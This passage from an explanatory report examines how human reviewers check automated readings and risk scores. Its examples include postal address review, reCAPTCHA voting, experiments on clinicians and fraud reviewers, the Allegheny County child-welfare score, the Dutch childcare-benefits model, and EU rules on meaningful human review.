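Reviewers work fast, averaging 879 images an hour, or one every 4.1 seconds, according to The Postal Record. Cheryl Robertson, a group leader at the centre, puts the target for fully trained staff at 7,150 keystrokes an hour. Together, these figures work out to about eight keystrokes per address, which is enough because reviewers use shortcuts and type only the missing parts.

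Reviewers sometimes complete a partial reading instead of correcting a full one or typing everything themselves. USPS's *Postal Operations*, which covers 2002, explains that the system often shows the machine's partial result with the image to save keystrokes. This is quick, but if the machine has misread the part it supplies, the reviewer has no particular reason to look at that part. Such a mistake usually delays a letter, but a firm that completed partly read bank account numbers this way would be taking a much larger risk.

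Some addresses cannot be completed from the image. One reviewer received a letter for "the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore". It had a ZIP code, so the reviewer sent it to the local post office, where someone might recognise the house. Invoice reviewers also need a way to refer unresolved cases to someone else, because they are more likely to guess if the form accepts only a value.

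Canada Post sent representatives to study the centre and decided to require printed addresses instead. A firm that receives many illegible invoices could likewise ask its suppliers for digital ones.

### How reCAPTCHA combined readings

The reCAPTCHA system had millions of people transcribe old books and newspapers without showing them the machine's answer. A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to block automated programs, usually by asking visitors to type distorted characters. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues replaced the random characters with scanned words that OCR had failed to read.

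Two OCR programs read each page. The system marked a word as suspicious if the programs disagreed about it or if it was not in an English dictionary. It then showed the word to a website visitor next to a control word with a known answer. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system recorded the visitor's answer for the suspicious word as a plausible reading.

Each human answer counted as one vote and each OCR reading as half a vote. A reading needed 2.5 votes to win, so two people who agreed with one of the programs were enough. If neither program matched the people's reading, three people had to agree. About 68% of suspicious words needed only two human answers, and 18% needed three. If six people rejected a word as unreadable before any reading won, the system discarded it.

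Von Ahn and colleagues tested the method on 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, containing 24,080 words. It got 216 words wrong (99.1% accuracy), while a standard OCR program got 3,976 wrong (83.5%). Two professionals had transcribed the same articles to provide the correct answers, and their version originally contained 189 errors. The researchers think the two probably typed some words differently from each other and then settled the differences wrongly, as also happened with the students' double entry.

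The most common reCAPTCHA errors came from the OCR step. Sometimes both OCR programs missed a word, so no person checked it. Both programs could also make the same mistake and produce a real word, such as reading "modern" as "modem". About 0.26% of the words that the system did not mark as suspicious were wrong. If three quarters of the words in the test were unmarked, as was typical for the books, about 47 of the 216 errors would have been in unmarked words.

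Showing cropped words to strangers works less well for invoices than for old newspapers. A person can tell "morning" from "warning" by looking at the cropped word alone, but cannot tell which field a cropped amount belongs to. A firm also cannot send its suppliers' bank details to strangers. It can still use the voting rule if a reviewer types the value without seeing the software's reading and each counts as one vote. A second reviewer is then needed only when the two differ.

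### A misread licence plate

One night in March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread Denise Green's licence plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, the number of a stolen vehicle. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the camera's photograph was too dark and blurred to read, and the officers in the car did not read the plate themselves. They radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. A sergeant who had heard the exchange then stopped Green without reading her full plate. Officers held her at gunpoint and handcuffed her before they discovered the mistake.

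The dispatcher's check could not have exposed the error, because it confirmed only that 5SOW750 was on the list of stolen vehicles. Someone had to look at the plate to establish whether that was the number on Green's car. The officers had another clue, because the stolen vehicle was a grey GMC truck and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The court ruled that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful.

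An accounts department can make the same mistake. If the software misreads a supplier number and the wrong number belongs to another supplier, a reviewer who looks it up in the supplier list will find a match, so the check has to start from the invoice. A named person also has to be responsible for the check, since the sergeant may well have assumed that the officers with the camera had already read the plate.

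### Highlighting only the doubtful fields

Many review screens, including the AWS sample system, highlight the fields with low confidence. Highlighting saves time, and the cost rule supports it up to a point. Suppose 3,800 fields are not highlighted, 1% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they look at. Checking all of these fields at €0.60 each would cost €2,280 and prevent about 30 errors, which would save €1,220, so the firm should leave them unchecked.

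This reasoning fails if the confidence scores are too high. In Kumar's invoice test, more than a quarter of the fields were wrong, but a screen that highlighted fields with a confidence below 0.5 would have highlighted almost nothing if it had used the model's token probabilities or stated confidence.

A firm can look for errors outside the highlighted fields by comparing the scanned answers with a separately typed copy, as a Brazilian health survey did. The survey's scanning software highlighted only the answers it could not recognise, and staff checked those by hand. Health professionals had also typed every questionnaire into a separate system. According to *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil*, the first comparison of the two versions found inconsistencies in 2.67% of the answers. Staff resolved them by checking the paper questionnaires. Some of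 the mistakes were presumably in the typed version, so the scanner's own error rate was probably lower.

Highlighting may also make reviewers less likely to notice errors elsewhere on the page. A reviewer who goes straight to a highlighted invoice number and then approves the invoice probably won't notice that the "total" is last month's balance, though one who has to read the whole invoice might. The experiments above did not measure this effect, so its size for invoices is uncertain.

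A firm can reduce the risk by also highlighting some randomly chosen high-confidence fields, without telling reviewers which ones they are. At 200 such fields a day, it would take 15 working days to collect enough for the larger audit described earlier. The firm could also highlight every bank account number, whatever its confidence.

### Second readers

A second reviewer helps most when the first reviewer's answer is hidden. If each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. If the second reviewer sees the first's approval and simply agrees, they will together miss close to 20%. Even with the answer hidden, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent when the print is bad, since a faint 3 can look like an 8 to everyone.

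*Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* concludes that such control did not make data entry more reliable and is an avoidable expense. Checking was more productive when an electronic filter chose the questionnaires. With a filter on the age entered, staff found 11 real mistakes in 416 questionnaires, compared with one in 800 chosen at random. With a filter on the number of children, they found 12 in 223, compared with nine in 800 chosen at random. A filter on age at marriage mostly produced false alarms.

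A firm with time for only one extra check should review values that break a rule, such as a total ten times the supplier's usual amount. It still needs random audits to estimate its error rate.

### Planted errors and reason codes

A firm can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by putting fields with known errors in the queue. If a reviewer catches 42 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 84%, give or take about ten percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A subtotal entered in place of the total is harder to catch than a total of €3,400,000 on a stationery invoice. The firm must also remove every planted error before it pays the invoices.

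Using known answers to measure people has good precedent. Barchard and colleagues planted errors to compare checking methods, and reCAPTCHA used control words to decide whose answers to count. The Postal Service tests its reviewers' speed and accuracy twice a week, although people may be more careful in a test than in ordinary work. But none of these examples shows that planting errors in daily work makes reviewers more accurate. Planted errors might keep reviewers alert, or might lead them to look for the obvious fakes and relax after finding one.

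The evidence is weaker still for reason codes, the short labels that a reviewer picks when changing a value, such as "misread character", "wrong field" or "supplier's mistake". None of the experiments described here tested whether having to choose a code makes reviewers more careful. The codes are more clearly useful for finding the causes of errors. If 60 of 100 corrections are labelled "wrong field" and come from one supplier's new template, the firm should retrain the software on that template. If most are misread characters, it should check its scanner first. Reviewers in a hurry may pick whichever label is at the top of the list, so the firm should compare a sample of the codes with the images before acting on them.

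## How people judge a flagged risk score

A reviewer who opens a flagged payment has the customer's records, the flag, and usually a score. The flag and the score are both informative, so they should influence the reviewer's judgment to some extent.

A reviewer who sees only a risk score can't tell which facts went into it, so it is hard to know how much to adjust it. Suppose a score means that a payment has a 15% probability of fraud, and the reviewer notices that the delivery and billing addresses differ. If this is four times as common among fraudulent payments as among genuine ones, the odds of fraud rise from 15:85 to 60:85, and the probability to 41%. But if the risk model has already used the two addresses, the probability is still 15%, and raising it would count the same evidence twice. A phone call to the cardholder would provide new evidence.

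### Too much trust and too little

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. A reviewer who would have put an applicant's risk at 10% might say 25% after seeing a score of 40%, even if the score rests on a mistyped income. Anchoring is one way automation bias can arise. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes: errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

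The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied forecasts of what people will do. This difference may only reflect which tasks researchers chose to study. If the pattern does hold in finance, reviewers would trust a machine's reading of an invoice too much and a credit score too little.

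False alarms give reviewers a good reason to become dismissive. Suppose a team gets 200 fraud alerts a day, of which 14 are real. A reviewer who dismisses every alert is right 93% of the time, and there is about a 23% chance that any 20 alerts in a row are all false ($0.93^{20}$). At €500 per missed fraud, dismissing all the alerts costs €7,000 a day, while reviewing them costs €1,000. Reviewing is therefore well worth it, even though it can seem pointless to someone who sees mostly false alarms.

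### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues observe how experienced staff respond to wrong scores in real work. The county's call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the software marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

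For some time, the software wrongly entered zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most of the scores it showed were still correct or nearly so, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

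The workers did use the score. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose recalculated score qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also seem to have noticed many of the errors. When the software showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases, compared with about 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. The results supported these decisions, since more than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Nobody knows how the families whose cases were closed would have fared if they had been investigated.

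Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases that the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled by mistake. Some of the families labelled by mistake may still have needed a visit for reasons the score left out.

The recalculated score is an imperfect standard because it sometimes used information that had changed since the call, such as which adult was the suspected abuser. A worker who heard the right name on the phone would then appear to have corrected the software, when the software had only lacked the name. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the zeros.

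The study suggests several reasons why the workers did well. They heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The software did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, or it might have discouraged workers from checking the records. The study could not test these reasons separately.

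### Telling people that the model deferred

Calculations of how well a person and a model will do together usually assume that people decide a deferred case as they would have decided it alone. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* by asking 198 people whether each of 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its best guess was right for exactly half.

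Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues, who did not measure effort or time, suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image.

Showing the model's guess reduced accuracy overall. Compared with no message, the guess alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. People were already inclined to agree with the model where it was right, so a correct guess could help less. They were also more likely to follow the guess when they were unsure of their own answer.

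These figures allow a rough estimate of when a firm should show the model's guess. If it is right in a share $a$ of the deferred cases, the gain and the loss cancel when

$$5.1a = 8.7(1-a), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a \approx 0.63.$$

The model was right on 57.7% of the images it would have deferred, so with that natural mix of right and wrong guesses, showing its guess would have lowered accuracy by only about 0.7 points. If a firm sends every invoice field with less than 98.5% confidence to review, most of the deferred values may well be right, and showing them could help on balance. The 63% applies only to these photographs, and Bondi and colleagues doubt their results would carry over to other data or to more expert reviewers.

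A later experiment found that telling clinicians a model has deferred to them can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American doctors and other clinicians nine cases each, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and the clinicians chose a treatment for each condition. They decided the first three cases without AI help. For the other six, half the clinicians saw all of an AI model's predictions, and the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

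The table shows how the clinicians did on the conditions where the model was wrong, or where the deferral system would have withheld its prediction:

| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI said it deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. They may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all first ticked a box confirming that the withheld prediction could be either positive or negative. Seeing predictions for other conditions may also have made those conditions easier to think of.

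Bondi's participants answered only one question about each image, so a deferral could not shift their attention to another answer. A loan review screen may be more like the clinicians' screen. It might show a high risk for unstable income, a low risk for false identity, and nothing for existing debts because the model has too little data. The reviewer may take the blank to mean that the debts are fine. The screen could instead state which debt records are missing and require a separate decision about the debts, although neither experiment tested this.

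Experience with such tools may help clinicians handle deferrals. Among clinicians who had never used one, the share of needed treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher after a deferral than without AI, compared with only two points higher among those who had. But the experienced group had only 78 people and a higher share of physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

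### Fraud reviewers with and without the score

In two experiments, the same three professional fraud reviewers assessed real purchases from the same online shop. Researchers from Feedzai were involved in both. The purchases came from the review band, where the shop's own model was uncertain. The reviewers first saw only the details of each purchase, then the details with the risk score, and finally the details, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The experiments tried three common methods of producing these lists.

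The earlier experiment (Jesus et al., 2021, *How can I choose an explainer?*) used purchases selected so that half were fraudulent. The later one (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa et al., 2022, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*) kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let reviewers pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague. Ranges in the table cover the three explanation methods.

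| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine purchases blocked | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half fraudulent (2021)** | | | | |
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 25.6–31.1% | 10.1–12.7% | 43.0–50.3 |
| **15% fraudulent (2022)** | | | | |
| Details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
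| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| With explanation | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 57.7–67.3 |

The score made reviewers faster both times, but it lowered their accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial share of fraud may have misled the reviewers, who knew from experience that most purchases in the band are genuine.

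The different shares of fraud do not explain the conflict by themselves. If the 2021 reviewers had caught frauds and blocked genuine purchases at the same rates in a sample with 15% fraud, the score would still have lowered their accuracy from 77% to 72%. The 77% almost matches the later experiment's accuracy without the score. Chance may explain much of the remaining conflict, because the 2021 experiment had only 200 purchases at each of the first two stages, and the changes in frauds caught and genuine purchases blocked were not statistically significant.

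Accuracy is also a poor measure of this work. In the 2022 sample, a reviewer who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real reviewers in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the purchase price. Wrongly blocking a genuine customer costs 0.8 times the price, because the shop may lose the sale and the customer's later business. If $F$ is the total value of missed frauds, $B$ that of blocked genuine purchases and $G$ that of all genuine purchases, the share lost is

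$$\frac{3F + 0.8B}{4G}.$$

The 4 in the formula represents the sale plus expected future business worth three times as much. Approving everything would lose about 13% if frauds were of average size. The reviewers lost 9.5% without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score mostly helped them avoid blocking genuine customers, which is the less expensive mistake, and they still missed half the frauds.

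The clearer benefit was speed, with reviewers saving an average of 28 seconds per purchase when they saw the score. They passed 2.2% of purchases to a senior colleague, down from 5.9% without the score. The researchers added ten minutes of review time for each referral. If the reported averages include that time, as the paper implies, fewer referrals account for about 22 of the 28 seconds. Reviewers learned the task as they went and always completed the stage without the score first, so practice may have contributed to the gains in both speed and accuracy.

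Explanations did not improve decisions in either experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier one showed a significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between the score alone and the score with an explanation. In the 2022 experiment, explanations slowed reviewers down and made them more confident. Reviewers said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, and in 27% to 36% with an explanation.

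The 2022 experiment also included meaningless explanations, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address. The reviewers recognised these as poor and rated the information on their screens lower, yet their decisions were about as good as with real explanations. A firm that asks its reviewers whether they like an explanation will therefore learn little about whether it helps them. In interviews, the reviewers asked for other information, such as how the highlighted facts compared with the firm's past decisions.

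### A queue full of one kind of case

The mix of cases in the queue can affect reviewers even if the screen shows no score. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first examined which cases three deferral methods send to people. One uses only the model's confidence, one compares that confidence with a prediction of human error, and one learns to classify and defer together.

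All three methods deferred a disproportionate share of the rare class to human reviewers. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung images. In a set of galaxy images, the researchers made one class rarer in the training data, and its share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two methods and 67% with the third.

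They then tested whether such a queue changes people's decisions. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had not left the browser tab more than once. Each person classified 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Half the images were smooth for one group, 90% for another, and 10% for the third. All groups saw images from the same two pools, and nobody received feedback or was told what share of the images were smooth.

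People were less accurate on whichever class was more common. They correctly classified 62% of smooth galaxies when these made up 90% of the images, 72% when they made up half, and 79% when they made up 10%. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the two unbalanced groups. Accuracy did not change over the 150 images, so fatigue is an unlikely cause.

Earlier research on visual search would suggest the opposite. In airport screening and mammography, people tend to miss rare things, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants behaved more like students who have answered B five times in a row and start to doubt that the next answer can also be B. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a longer run of identical answers were more often wrong. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers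 looked for an explanation after seeing the results, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

A fraud queue may consist mostly of genuine payments, because a rare class can be overrepresented in a queue and still be a small part of it. If the X-rays to be classified had the same mix as the training images, those with a collapsed lung would make up at most about 15% of the queue. If 20 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and a firm reviews 200, even a queue that contains every fraud is 90% genuine. Reviewers would suspect too many genuine customers if they behaved like the people who classified galaxies, and would miss frauds if they behaved like airport screeners.

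The online shop's reviewers missed about half the frauds and blocked less than a fifth of the genuine purchases. These results don't settle the question, because fraudsters try to look genuine, so frauds may be harder to recognise. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. A firm could also tell reviewers what share of last month's queue turned out to be fraudulent, though none of these studies tested whether that helps.

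### Hard cases and lost practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, foresaw several of these difficulties in factories and aircraft. She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to people. Those people then have an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks and often little support.

Those tasks also become harder because the person no longer does the easy ones. Manual skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge less readily if they seldom need it. An experienced operator who has watched an automatic process for months may have lost the skill to run it by the time something goes wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would never learn those skills.

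The Allegheny County workers had learned to assess cases before the launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired afterward would be as good at noticing wrong scores, but they cannot tell from their data. A credit reviewer who joins a lender today may lack the equivalent skills. If the model approves every ordinary applicant, the reviewer sees only doubtful ones and has little sense of what an ordinary application looks like.

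Bainbridge also doubted that people can watch over a reliable machine. Even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She considered monitoring one of the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible". The person monitoring must also judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the firm installed it because it decides better than people do.

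As a remedy, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A payment company could similarly show each reviewer a few randomly chosen payments a day without a flag or score. If a reviewer handles 47 payments a day at €5 per review, five practice cases would cost €25. The company needs random checks anyway to evaluate its automatic decisions, so the same cases could serve both purposes.

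Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by examples and earlier research, mostly on industrial control, where a person may have to take over within minutes. Fraud reviewers make decisions all day, so they are less likely to fall out of practice altogether. Her point that the mix of work changes carries over best. As the model improves, reviewers see fewer ordinary cases, so a more successful system may require more spending on their training.

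### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff would check by hand. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority had unlawfully discriminated by using whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. In 2021, it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

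Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who checked the flagged applications were not told why the model had given a family a high score. They therefore could not know that nationality had contributed to the score, or discount the score for that reason. The flag could also make an ordinary gap in the paperwork look suspicious.

The call workers in Allegheny County also saw a score without an explanation, and they caught many errors. They had the original call and records, and their task was to decide whether a child might need help. The Dutch officials were looking for mistakes and fraud in applications that a system had flagged as risky. No comparable study measured how often the Dutch officials corrected the model, so the difference in outcomes may have had other causes. The model was also only one part of the scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly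 treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Under its all-or-nothing approach, the authority could reclaim the whole benefit from parents who could not document a small part of their costs.

### When the law counts a review as real

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan can be such a decision. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when another law authorises it or when the person has explicitly consented. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

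A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every result. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees a score but cannot open the applicant's file does not meet that standard.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer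 loan.

The ruling gives no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. A lender can measure how often its reviewers depart from the score, but the figure is hard to interpret. The Allegheny County workers closed about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, so the label did not decide the outcome. But reviewers who depart from a score in only 1% of cases may be rubber-stamping it, or the score may be very good. The lender could find out which by giving them test applications with deliberately wrong scores and complete files.

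Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the clinicians who confirmed that they understood the deferral message still missed more of the needed treatments.

The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A lender's credit score therefore falls under Article 14, while the same bank's fraud score generally does not. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the *National Law Review*'s report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.
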